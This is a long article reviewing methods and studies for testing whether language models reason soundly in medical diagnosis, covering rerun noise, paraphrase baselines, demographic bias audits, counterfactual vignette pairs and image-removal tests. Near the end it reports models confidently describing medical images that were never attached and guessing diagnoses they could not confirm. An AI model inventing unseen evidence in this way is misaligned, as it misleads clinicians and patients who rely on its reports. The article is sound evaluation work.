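In an invented example, an evaluator runs 200 vignettes twice unchanged and once with an edit. Twelve answers differ between the two unchanged runs, so the noise floor is 6%. Thirty answers, or 15%, differ between the original and edited versions, which is 9 points above the floor. A single rerun gives only a rough floor, since 12 changes in 200 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 10%. More runs of both versions would narrow this range. They would also reveal shifts that leave the most common answer in place, such as a model naming chlamydia in 19 of 20 runs before the edit and 17 of 20 after it.

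Now suppose that 22 of the 30 changed answers went from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, a net loss of 14 correct answers, or 7 percentage points of accuracy. McNemar's test estimates how easily chance could produce such an uneven split. It ignores the 170 cases with the same answer both times, because they don't show whether the edit helped or hurt. If the edit did neither, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would usually be close to 15 and 15. The test squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum: (22 − 8)²/30 ≈ 6.5. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about once in a hundred tests (p ≈ 0.01).

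This tests the fall in accuracy, not the 9-point excess. If an edit made 15 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right, McNemar's statistic would be zero, but the flip rate would still be 15%. To test the excess, the evaluator can use the same formula with the number of cases that flipped only after the edit and the number that flipped only on the rerun. In real results, some answers also change from one wrong answer to another, which counts as a flip but doesn't affect accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models each flipped about 19.5% of their answers under one type of edit, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

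A rerun is also a weak baseline, because every edit changes the wording as well as the fact it is meant to change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue that an edit should count as having an effect only if it changes more answers than a harmless paraphrase that alters about as much text. DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 MedQA vignettes, and 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. In the invented example, if a paraphrase had flipped 28 answers, the 30 flips after the edit would be evidence of little more than sensitivity to wording.

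This removes most of the evidence that gender in particular was acting as a shortcut, but a model that changes one diagnosis in seven when a sentence is reworded is still unreliable. The direction of the changes also matters, because paraphrases might scatter the answers while a gender swap pushes them all the same way, even if both change answers equally often. Yang and colleagues therefore also test for a consistent direction, and they found a clear gender bias in a non-medical task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

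### Tone, wording and typing errors

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested four models, including GPT-4 and two versions of Llama 3, on about 200 patient messages edited in nine ways. The researchers first removed conditions tied to one sex. They then swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, or put the text in all capitals or all lower case. The models advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or other resource.

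The edits changed the advice on managing at home 7.3 points more often than plain reruns did, and about 4.6 of those points were changes towards less care. Colourful language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points, and capitals the smallest, at 5.4. The averages for the other two questions were about 3 points. A gender swap (7.8 points) had about as much effect as typing errors (7.0) or exclamation marks (6.8), which looks more like general fragility than a set of separate biases. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern outside medicine, where different kinds of edit acted largely as interchangeable noise. Colourful language may be an exception, since it also had an effect in *Sense and Sensitivity*.

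The edits did not change the models' overall accuracy on the patient messages, but they lowered it by an average of 7.5 points on a second set of 1,333 written cases, where the models had to name the diagnosis. Even adding extra spaces lowered accuracy on these cases by 8.7 points. The models may have memorized some of the cases, since most came from MedQA, and any edit moves a memorized question further from its published wording. The study did not test this explanation.

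In a companion study, *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) showed similar edits to 36 medical students and reported that the models were more sensitive to gender and style than the students were. Yang and colleagues re-analysed these data against a paraphrase baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. Chance alone would produce about six significant results in 120 tests at the usual 5% threshold.

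In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) tested seven models in December 2025 and January 2026. They used 240 cases, 40 for each of six changes to the narrative: irrelevant detail, lay wording, emotional language, scrambled chronology, different demographics, and a patient whose account contradicts the findings. Lay wording hardly affected the larger models. When the task was to pick the most urgent complaint, GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max each got 39 of 40 cases right in clinical language. With lay wording, each got 38 right, missing two it had previously got right and correctly answering the one it had missed.

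The contradictory patient caused more trouble. This is not really an invariance test, though, because a patient's denial of drinking is evidence, even if it is weak when blood results suggest otherwise. GPT-5 reversed 9 of its 33 correct answers, which the paper reports as a flip rate of 27.3%. That rate omits five wrong answers that became right. When both kinds of change are counted, McNemar's statistic is (9 − 5)²/14 = 1.1, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about three times in ten. A small Qwen model with extra medical training lost 14 correct answers and gained 6, which gives a statistic of 3.2 (p about 0.07). The paper calls this model's reversals highly significant, but the p-value it cites comes from a comparison with DeepSeek.

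Typing errors may do less damage than expected. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT, an older medical model, on text corrupted with typing errors, sound-alike words and deletions at three levels of severity. Performance held steady or improved in 151 of 270 combinations and fell below half its original level in 15. Deletions did the most harm, but they are often a poor test of irrelevant changes because they can remove a fact the model needs. The models labelled the emotion in tweets, sorted medical abstracts and answered questions about a patient's notes, tasks that are only loosely related to diagnosis.

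Most of these studies measured triage or treatment, and some evidence suggests that diagnoses are steadier. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* (Harada, 2026) tested three small models on six invented emergency cases, using 21 ordinary wordings of the instructions. In all nine combinations of model and prompt setting, the recommended actions changed more than the diagnoses. By the last stage of each case, the top action differed from the one given under the neutral wording in 25% to 58% of comparisons. Six cases are very few, but the result makes sense because the choice between admitting a patient and waiting is often closer than the choice between diagnoses. An evaluator interested in diagnostic reasoning should measure the diagnosis itself.

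### Race, sex and income labels

Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added a sentence giving the patient's race and sex to the start of 150 MedQA questions. They tested six versions of the sentence on six models, including GPT-4o mini and MedGemma 27B. Of 5,400 answers, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the model's answer to the question without the sentence. The paper also gives a rate for each model, from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36%, which is higher than the overall 20.3%, so they probably count the questions on which at least one version of the sentence changed the answer.

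The 20.3% is a poor estimate of demographic bias. The models ran at temperature 0.7, so answers could change between runs even without an edit, and the paper does not subtract this noise. The added sentence also gave an age, often 45, that could contradict the case. In one vignette, a sentence about a 45-year-old white man was added before the description of a 25-year-old woman with double vision. MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six labels, but its original reasoning had relied partly on the patient being a young adult, so the edit had removed real evidence. The demographic pair that Shen and colleagues print also changes clinical evidence. A 45-year-old male engineer with a crushing feeling in his chest becomes a 68-year-old female cleaner who mainly complains of itchy feet and mentions that her chest felt a bit tight, and any doctor might respond differently to those two patients.

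Mahmud Omar and colleagues ran a much larger study, which Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) summarises. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. They compared these with physicians' judgements and with each model's answer to the same case without a label, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). Models more often sent patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluation. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times more often than was clinically indicated. They also recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients than for others. The income result is especially persuasive because both groups had a label,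 so extra text alone can't explain the difference.

That explanation is harder to rule out in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), because only the edited case had a block of extra patient context. Giving the original a block with neutral content would have been a better control. The prompt also told the models to ignore race, insurance, housing and similar details, which could hide part of the effect a hospital would see without that instruction. Prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases in Omar's study, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*.

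Young and Matthews chose their baselines more carefully and found almost no evidence that the patient's race or sex changed the models' answers. They tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases, varying the patient's sex and using four races, indicated by a label or only a name. They compared the answers for each patient with those for a White man with the same case and random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices as far as possible. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and every difference in estimated pain was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The results on opioids are less conclusive, because the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. Depending on that choice, the same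 White man received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with Omar's. Young and Matthews did not test housing, income or sexuality. They cite a triage audit in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Current models may be better trained to avoid reacting to race than to social circumstances. The studies also used different models and clinical questions, so this is only a guess.

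An evaluator who uses names to signal race should also swap names within a group. *EQUITRIAGE* does this by replacing "Keisha" with "Aaliyah", both Black women's names in its list. If that swap flips as many answers as changing the group does, race is probably not the cause of the flips.

### When age, sex or ancestry is evidence

Demographic details are sometimes relevant to the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues state that their method measures a model's sensitivity to a detail, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Evaluators have to decide case by case whether a detail should affect the diagnosis, before they see the model's answers.

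A detail suits an invariance test if changing it would not change the probability of any plausible diagnosis, given everything else in the vignette. If the urethritis patient were a woman with the same symptoms and results, a doctor should give more weight to a bladder infection, which is much more common in women, even though the empty culture still counts against it. Changing the patient's sex is therefore not a clean test here. Changing his ethnicity is a cleaner test because, although rates of chlamydia differ between ethnic groups, his sexual history and urine results are so much more informative that the answer should not change.

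The same detail can be evidence for one question and irrelevant to another. A patient's ancestry matters when a doctor is considering whether sickle cell disease could be causing attacks of bone pain. Once the patient has that diagnosis, ancestry does not indicate how much an attack hurts, so Young and Matthews could include a sickle cell crisis among the cases in their pain study.

Removing conditions that affect only one sex is a common precaution, but it isn't enough because lupus, gallstones and many other diseases occur in both sexes at different rates. *EQUITRIAGE* excluded pregnancy and complaints involving organs such as the ovaries and prostate, which affected only 22 vignettes, about 0.2%. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, clinicians rejected at least 9.6% of cases for each gender edit.

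If a detail is relevant, the evaluator should check the direction and size of the change in the model's answer instead of requiring no change. A doctor might reasonably ask about mental health somewhat more often in a group with higher rates of depression, but that would not justify six or seven times as many assessments as are clinically indicated. When clinicians can't agree on whether a detail matters, it is best to leave the case out of the main flip rate and report it separately.

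### Why stability is not enough

A flip rate means little without the model's accuracy on both versions of each vignette. A model that answered "chlamydia" every time would never change its answer, so it would pass any invariance test without using any information about the patient.

Other measures of stability can fail in the opposite way. *The MedPerturb Dataset* uses mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the edited one, and treats a high value as a sign of stability. If a model always gives the same answer, there is nothing to predict, so its mutual information is zero and it appears unstable. The models in that study almost never recommended managing at home and nearly always recommended tests or other resources, so some of the reported gap between them and the medical students may come from this lack of variety.

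Shen and colleagues offer a compressed version of Qwen3 as an example of false stability. It had some of the lowest flip rates in the study but picked out few of the relevant facts from long, noisy stories, and they conclude that its judgements were "absent, not stable". They are right to warn that low flip rates can be misleading, but this model is a weak example. On the contradiction cases, it was right 38 times out of 40 before the edit and 37 times after it, so it was clearly making judgements. Their measure of fact extraction is also hard to interpret, because the printed formula cannot give a value above about 3.3, yet some reported values are above 6.

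Accuracy and stability together don't show that a model is reasoning clinically. Textbook cases are easy to get right in any wording, and a model would probably still recognise a question it had memorised despite a few typing errors or a change of tone.

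## Changing the findings that should affect the diagnosis

An evaluator has to change findings that should affect the diagnosis, as well as details that shouldn't. Suppose the urine culture of the man with urethritis had grown *E. coli*, with the rest of the vignette unchanged. The best diagnosis would then be an ordinary urinary infection. This altered copy is called a counterfactual variant because it differs from the original in one decisive finding, which should change the diagnosis or its probability. A model that answers "chlamydia" to both versions gets only the original right.

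Good pairs are hard to write. None of the four original options fits the man with *E. coli*, so the evaluator has to add one or ask for a free-text answer. He could also have chlamydia, because his sexual history is unchanged and a positive *E. coli* culture doesn't rule it out. Clinicians should therefore diagnose both versions, ideally before seeing the intended answers, and the evaluator should keep the pair only if the clinicians agree that the best answers differ.

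### Reversing a diagnosis or shifting its probability

Few findings settle a diagnosis on their own. If the vignette added that the man's recent partner had tested positive for chlamydia, chlamydia would become more likely, but it was already the best answer, so a model would give the same diagnosis whether it used the new sentence or overlooked it. To tell which it did, the evaluator has to ask for the probability of chlamydia before and after the edit.

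Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the change:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a test result is how often the result occurs in people with the disease, divided by how often it occurs in people without it. Take a patient with a 15% chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The odds of an embolism are 0.15/0.85, or about 0.176. A result with a likelihood ratio of 0.1 lowers the odds to 0.0176, which is a probability of 1.7%. A result with a ratio of 1.7 raises them to 0.30, or 23%.

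These numbers are illustrative, but both ratios would fit a single blood test that is positive in about 96% of patients with an embolism and 56% of those without one. This test is much better at ruling out an embolism than at confirming it. Even after a positive result, the patient probably has something else, so a model's top diagnosis might rightly be the same whether the result is positive or negative. The result still matters, because a doctor might order a scan if the probability of an embolism is 23% but not if it is 1.7%.

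The evaluator divides the model's odds after the result by its odds before, which gives the likelihood ratio the model in effect used. The model's score is the logarithm of that ratio divided by the logarithm of the correct one, or the share of the correct shift that the model made. A score of 1 means the model moved by the right amount, between 0 and 1 means it moved too little, above 1 means it moved too far, and below 0 means it moved the wrong way. In these invented examples, the model starts at a probability of 15%.

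| Correct likelihood ratio | Correct probability | Model's probability | Ratio the model used | Share of correct shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 20% | 1.4 | −0.15 (wrong way) |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 5% | 0.30 | 0.53 (too little) |
| 1.7 | 23% | 60% | 8.5 | 4.0 (too far) |

This method separates a bad update from a bad starting point. A model that began at 40% and fell to 6% after the negative test would be well above the correct 1.7%, but it would have moved by almost exactly the right amount. The score becomes erratic when the correct ratio is close to 1, because the evaluator is then dividing by nearly zero. For those findings, the change in percentage points is a better measure. Multiplying the ratios for several findings is valid only if the findings are independent among patients with the disease and among patients without it. Some findings, such as a fast pulse and a low oxygen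 level, often occur together.

### Pairs in which the diagnosis should change

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 217 pairs of cases about pregnancy, women's health and children's health. Three clinicians wrote every case in the voice of a patient or parent. In one, a parent says their ten-day-old baby, who was delivered by a traditional birth attendant, refuses to eat. The clinicians made the second case in each pair by changing as few details of the first as they could, such as a symptom, its severity, its timing, a risk factor or another illness. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged whether each answer matched the intended diagnosis.

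The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate, which is how often the model got the variant in a pair wrong when it had diagnosed the original correctly.

| Model | Originals correct | Bias Trap Rate | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 54.8% | 50.4% | 27.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.0% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| Nemotron 120B | 72.4% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.4% | 25.6% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.0% | 25.8% | 60.8% |

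Adewuyi and colleagues attribute these failures to "diagnostic fixation", in which a model keeps the original diagnosis after the decisive finding has changed. However, their rate counts any wrong answer to the variant, including a new wrong diagnosis. Their full counts for GPT-4o, an older model that they gave a search tool, show little sign of fixation. GPT-4o failed 36% of the variants whether it had got the original right (60 of 167) or wrong (18 of 50).

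Getting the original right made no difference to how GPT-4o did on the variant. It diagnosed 77% of the originals and 64% of the variants correctly. If its two answers in each pair were unrelated, it would get both right in 0.77 × 0.64 = 49% of pairs, which is what it scored. Fixation could still be present if something else cancelled it out, such as a tendency to know both diseases in a pair or neither. But the paper treats the drop of 16 to 28 points between single cases and whole pairs as a sign of fragility, and for GPT-4o most of that drop comes from requiring two right answers instead of one.

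A search tool can lose a decisive finding if it looks up reference texts by their similarity to the whole case, because it will find nearly the same passages for both halves of a pair. Adewuyi and colleagues made the system list the findings separately, search for how each poorly covered finding changes the patient's management, and follow instructions to consider all the findings. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Bias Trap Rate fell from 25.8% to 20.3%, or from about 46 pairs to 36.

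*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of fixation. It introduced the Bias Trap Rate and defined it more narrowly, counting only variants for which the model repeats the old diagnosis. GPT-5 diagnosed 54.3% of the originals correctly. On the variants of those cases, it gave the correct diagnosis 29% of the time, repeated the old one 52% of the time and moved to a third disease 19% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old diagnosis 61% of the time.

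The low score on the originals partly reflects how hard they were. Chen and colleagues drew their 5,383 pairs from a public dataset of simulated patients and chose originals in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally probable, so even an ideal diagnostician would miss many of them. But the near-tie makes the results on the variants harder to excuse, since a model that starts close to even odds should switch easily when the distinguishing findings are changed to favour the rival disease.

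This conclusion depends on whether the variants are sound. A language model rewrote the cases, and three models, including GPT-5, voted on whether each variant pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians then rated 1,500 pairs and accepted 96.1% of them. Approving a pair is easier than diagnosing the cases in it, so it would be useful to compare the models' accuracy with that of physicians diagnosing the same cases. The tested models had particular trouble with pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, which can resemble anxiety and flu respectively. Favouring the more common disease is sensible unless a finding is strong enough to outweigh how common it is, and the models may have given such findings too little weight.

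A model can have a low Bias Trap Rate and still diagnose poorly. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had the lowest rate, 36.7%, of the models Chen and colleagues tested without extra tools, but it got both halves right in only 3.2% of pairs. When it diagnosed an original correctly, it gave a third disease for the variant about 42% of the time. Evaluators should therefore report how often a model is right, how often it keeps the old diagnosis and how often it gives a different wrong one.

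### Evidence that arrives in stages

A doctor usually learns the findings one at a time and has to revise the diagnosis along the way. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using conversations between a triage nurse and a patient in an emergency department. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated the patient's urgency from 1 to 5. They did so after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again at four later points.

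Srirag and colleagues scored the ratings with a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement with the correct levels, 0 is chance agreement, and large errors lower the score more than small ones. The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record. In the conversations they scored lower at every point, and they improved little, if at all, after the chief complaint. Deleting the first four turns changed the scores from then on, but deleting up to half of the later turns made almost no difference.

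The final scores returned to normal when the researchers moved the complaint to the end of the conversation. This doesn't fit the usual meaning of "anchoring", which is giving too much weight to whatever comes first. The models seem to depend heavily on what the complaint says, wherever it appears. Some of this dependence is appropriate, because the early steps of the urgency scale rest largely on the complaint and the first vital signs.

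The later turns probably contained useful information, judging by a comparison with clinicians. Three clinicians and the six models rated 50 of the conversations, and at each point they could commit to a rating or wait for more. The clinicians tended to wait longer than the models and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. The models could also find relevant facts in the later turns. Claude and GPT-5.5 picked out an average of 3.8 of the same warning signs in the most urgent simulated cases, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent.

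Srirag and colleagues also measured the probability that the four open-weight models gave to the correct rating. From the first point to the last, the average negative logarithm of this probability rose by between 0.74 and 1.82, which means the typical probability fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. This may be because the models became more confident in a rating they had already chosen.

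Language models generated 425 of the conversations, though 50 that clinicians wrote showed a similar pattern. It is less clear that the result extends to diagnosis. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 models that diagnosed more accurately when they had more clinical information. The models did worst early in a case, when they had to list possible diagnoses with little information.

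### Script concordance tests

Medical educators have long tested how people revise a diagnosis, for example with script concordance tests. Each item gives a short case, a possible diagnosis and a new piece of information. The examinee rates how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). In the embolism example, a rating of −2 would suit the negative test result and +1 the positive one.

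Experts often disagree about such questions, so the answer key for these tests comes from a panel of experienced doctors who answer every item. Examinees usually get full credit for the panel's most common answer and partial credit for any other answer that a panellist chose. If ten panellists choose −1 and five choose −2, an examinee gets one point for −1 and half a point for −2.

Scores rise with training, which is some evidence that the method measures clinical skill. In *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009), medical students averaged 51.6, residents 71.2 and specialists 76.7.

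Liam McCoy and colleagues gave language models 750 of these questions from ten medical datasets, and compared the models with 1,070 students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, a preprint from February 2025, GPT-4o scored highest of four models, at 63.6%. The published version covers ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 67.8%. The models, all of which are now old, matched or beat the students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

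The pattern of errors is more informative than the total score. Jiang and colleagues note that the models chose −2 and +2 too often and rarely chose 0 (no change). A model that rarely chooses 0 is treating uninformative details as evidence, which invariance tests are also designed to detect. The total score combines different kinds of error, so a model that answers +2 when the whole panel chose +1 gets no credit, even though its answer was in the right direction. The panel may also be wrong, so a high score shows agreement with doctors and not necessarily a correct use of probability.

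Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) wrote 787 similar items from 194 real emergency cases for *ER-Reason*, and their scoring penalizes larger errors more. Each disagreement is weighted by the distance between the two ratings divided by 4, so confusing +2 with +1 counts a quarter as much as confusing +2 with −2. The final score is 1 minus the ratio of the total weighted disagreement to the amount expected by chance. In the current version of the study, eight models scored between 0.54 and 0.69, with GPT-5.2 at 0.68. Letting GPT-5.2 reason at length did not improve its score.

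Two emergency physicians chose the same rating only 52.6% of the time, so we shouldn't expect a model to match either of them on every item. They agreed more closely when they ranked the possible diagnoses at the end of each case, with a correlation of 0.77. The models' rankings had correlations of 0.44 to 0.63 with the physicians' consensus. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the first compares two individuals and the others compare models with an agreed answer, but the models were probably worse than the physicians.

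In one case from Mehandru and colleagues, GPT-5.2 moved in the wrong direction along the way but still reached the right diagnosis. An evaluator who checked only the final answer would have missed this. Still, seven of the eight models were more accurate when they rated each new finding in turn than when they got all the evidence at once. The models in the triage study did better with the complete record, so the format of the evidence and the task may matter more than whether the evidence arrives in stages.

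### Causal questions about HIV treatment

Evaluators can also ask a model about causes directly. Prosperi, Rancati and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, did this with yes-or-no questions about HIV drugs, at three levels of difficulty:

- Association: do patients who take these two drugs together have more of a certain complication?
- Intervention: if this patient starts the second drug, will the risk rise?
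- Counterfactual: this patient took both drugs and had the complication. Would leaving out the second drug have prevented it?

The last type of question asks the model to imagine a change, whereas a counterfactual variant changes the vignette itself to test how the model responds. A model might answer the question well and still overlook the same fact in a vignette.

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B wrote 60 of these questions and their intended answers. Several older models then answered each question five times. The larger ones usually gave the same answer each time, with kappas from 0.62 to 0.96, but none scored above 0.41 for agreement with the intended answers. This agreement was weakest on the counterfactual questions.

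In one setup, Llama 3.3 70B was the most self-consistent model, at 0.96, and also the furthest from the intended answers, at 0.15. It didn't distinguish between intervention questions whose intended answer was "yes" and those whose intended answer was "no", answering "yes" to 80% of each.

The intended answers are themselves doubtful. One question describes a patient with a history of muscle disease who takes the HIV drug bictegravir and develops muscle damage after starting atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug. It asks whether he would have avoided the damage without atorvastatin. The intended answer is "no", because the two drugs don't interact. Of the models' 50 answers, 43 were "yes" and the rest were uncertain. Five of the six expert reviewers rated "no" highly, yet several commented that atorvastatin can damage muscle on its own. The models may have been answering a different but equally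 reasonable question. The study is better evidence about the models' consistency than about whether they understand the causes of side effects.

### What a model can pass without causal reasoning

A model can pass most paired tests, including the *E. coli* one, through learned associations alone. Chen and colleagues built their variants by inserting typical features of the rival disease, so a model with good associations and no causal understanding should have done well. A failure on their pairs is therefore more informative than a pass.

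A harder edit changes the meaning of a finding that is already in the case. Suppose the man with urethritis had taken leftover antibiotics the day before his urine test. The culture would still be empty, but the drug might have stopped ordinary bacteria from growing, so the result would be much weaker evidence against a bladder infection. Chlamydia might remain the best answer, but its probability should fall. Taking antibiotics is not a sign of either disease, so the model has to work out how they affect the culture result. Doctors know this problem well, so it may also be in the model's training data, but the model is less likely to have learned an answer for rarer combinations.

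Conflicting findings are also useful. If the culture grew *E. coli* and the man's recent partner had tested positive for chlamydia, a good answer would consider both infections and recommend a specific test for chlamydia. A model that follows whichever finding it associates most strongly with a disease would name only one. The benchmark *SUP-MIMIC* (2026) is designed to test models on contradictory evidence, and three physicians confirmed that its structured patient data are sufficient for a reliable diagnosis. Any set of cases with conflicting findings needs a similar check, because a model shouldn't lose marks for failing to settle a case that doctors can't settle.

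Such cases take longer to write, and clinicians will disagree about more of them. When a model fails one, the evaluator can ask it separately whether antibiotics can make a urine culture falsely negative. If it answers correctly but ignored the antibiotics in the vignette, it has the knowledge but didn't apply it.

### Four profiles

Together, irrelevant and decisive edits give four profiles.

| Profile | After an irrelevant edit | After a decisive edit | In the urethritis case |
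|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Answer stays the same | Answer changes correctly | Ignores where he met his partner; changes to urinary infection when *E. coli* grows |
| Inert | Answer stays the same | Answer stays the same | Answers "chlamydia" every time |
| Unstable | Answer changes | Answer changes | Changes its answer after either edit |
| Reversed | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Changes its answer when the trip is removed, but not when *E. coli* grows |

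An inert model, which keeps its answer after both irrelevant and decisive edits, may have memorised the question or may default to a common disease. An unstable model, which often changes its answer after both, can look responsive if an evaluator tests only decisive edits. If a model changes 40% of its answers after irrelevant edits and 45% after decisive ones, only the 5-point difference could reflect the clinical content, and even that might be noise. The reversed profile, in which answers change after irrelevant edits but not after decisive ones, is the strongest sign of a shortcut because the answer depends on an irrelevant detail.

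No standard cut-offs separate these profiles. The evaluator should compare both kinds of edit against the same paraphrase baseline, and count a decisive edit as a success only if the model changes its answer to the correct new diagnosis. Evaluators can also apply this approach to images, by swapping the picture, and to written rationales, by checking whether the explanation changes with the finding.

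The evaluator should also work out the profile for each case before averaging. A model that is responsive on half the cases and reversed on the other half changes its answer after 50% of irrelevant edits and 50% of decisive ones, the same averages as a model that changes its answers at random half the time. The first model may be using the findings properly in one specialty and following a shortcut in another. Grouping the cases by disease or type of finding can show where it is safe to investigate further and where the model has already failed.

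## Testing whether a model that reads images uses them

Sometimes the decisive finding is in an image. Suppose the man with urethritis also has a discharge, and his vignette includes a microscope photograph of a stained smear. If the smear shows white cells but no bacteria, chlamydia is still the best answer. If it shows pairs of bacteria inside the white cells, he almost certainly has gonorrhoea, whether or not he also has chlamydia. Many current models accept images along with text. A model that answers "chlamydia" when the smear shows no bacteria may have used the image or only the text.

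An evaluator can use three tests to check whether a model uses an image. The first removes the image. A model that needed it should then respond that it is missing, or at least do much worse. The second is a counterfactual variant that changes only the image, replacing it with one that supports another answer, such as the smear with bacteria. The third is an invariance test, which keeps the image and rewords the question. It can reveal an unreliable model, but a model that doesn't use images can still pass it.

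### Removing the image

In a preprint from September 2025, researchers at Microsoft Research tested GPT-5 and several other models on illustrated questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.9% on 1,141 questions from *JAMA*, and from 80.9% to 67.6% on 743 from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Clinicians who rated the *JAMA* questions judged that the text was usually enough to answer them, so the small drop on those questions is not evidence of a shortcut.

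The more useful results come from 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians judged to need the image. The researchers also swapped the images in a set of 40 questions.

| Model | 175 questions, with image | 175 questions, no image | 40 questions, original image | 40 questions, swapped image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 37.1% | 80.8% | 47.5% |
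| o3 | 61.7% | 37.7% | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 33.7% | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 3.4% | 36.7% | 41.7% |

Guessing among the five options would score 20%. To reach 37.7% without images, GPT-5 would have to know the answers to about 22% of the questions and guess the rest. The same calculation with images gives 58%, so GPT-5 seems to have needed the images for most, but not all, of the questions it could answer without guessing.

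Some of that 22% may come from legitimate reasoning about the text. Even when a question needs its image, the text can help narrow the answer. A dermatologist who knows only that an elderly farmer has a slowly growing spot on his ear can rule out some diagnoses. Doctors answering the 175 questions without the images would probably beat 20% too, and their score would be a better baseline than chance.

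Another of the Microsoft tests provides evidence against the simplest form of memorisation, in which GPT-5 had learned the correct answer to each question. The researchers kept the correct answer and replaced between one and all four of the wrong options. A model that had memorised the correct answer should still have chosen it, but with all four wrong options replaced, GPT-5 scored 20.0% without the image and 90.9% with it. The researchers conclude that the models had relied on superficial patterns in the original options.

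The strength of that conclusion depends on the new options, which the preprint describes as plausible alternatives. If they fitted the text as well as the correct answer did, even a good doctor could only have guessed without the image. If they were irrelevant to the case, a model reasoning from the patient's history should have found the questions easier, so a fall to chance would be strong evidence that it wasn't reasoning that way.

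GPT-4o scored 3.4%, the lowest result in the table and below chance, because it often refused to choose an option without the image. Refusing is the right behaviour when a question can't be answered without a picture, so evaluators should count refusals separately from wrong answers. They can also include "unknown" as an option. When the researchers replaced one wrong option with "unknown", GPT-5's score without images rose to 42.9%, so on many questions it still picked a diagnosis it had no way to confirm.

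### Models that describe missing images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent models 200 questions about images, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", with no image attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call this a mirage. For example, when asked to identify the tissue on a missing microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

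Gemini 3 Pro was also asked to diagnose five kinds of image, 200 times each, with no image attached. It reported disease more often than a normal result, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. The prompt falsely stated that an image was attached, which makes the mistake more understandable, but a hospital's software could easily create the same situation if an upload failed. Models detected missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through programming interfaces, so evaluators should test a model through the interface the clinic will use.

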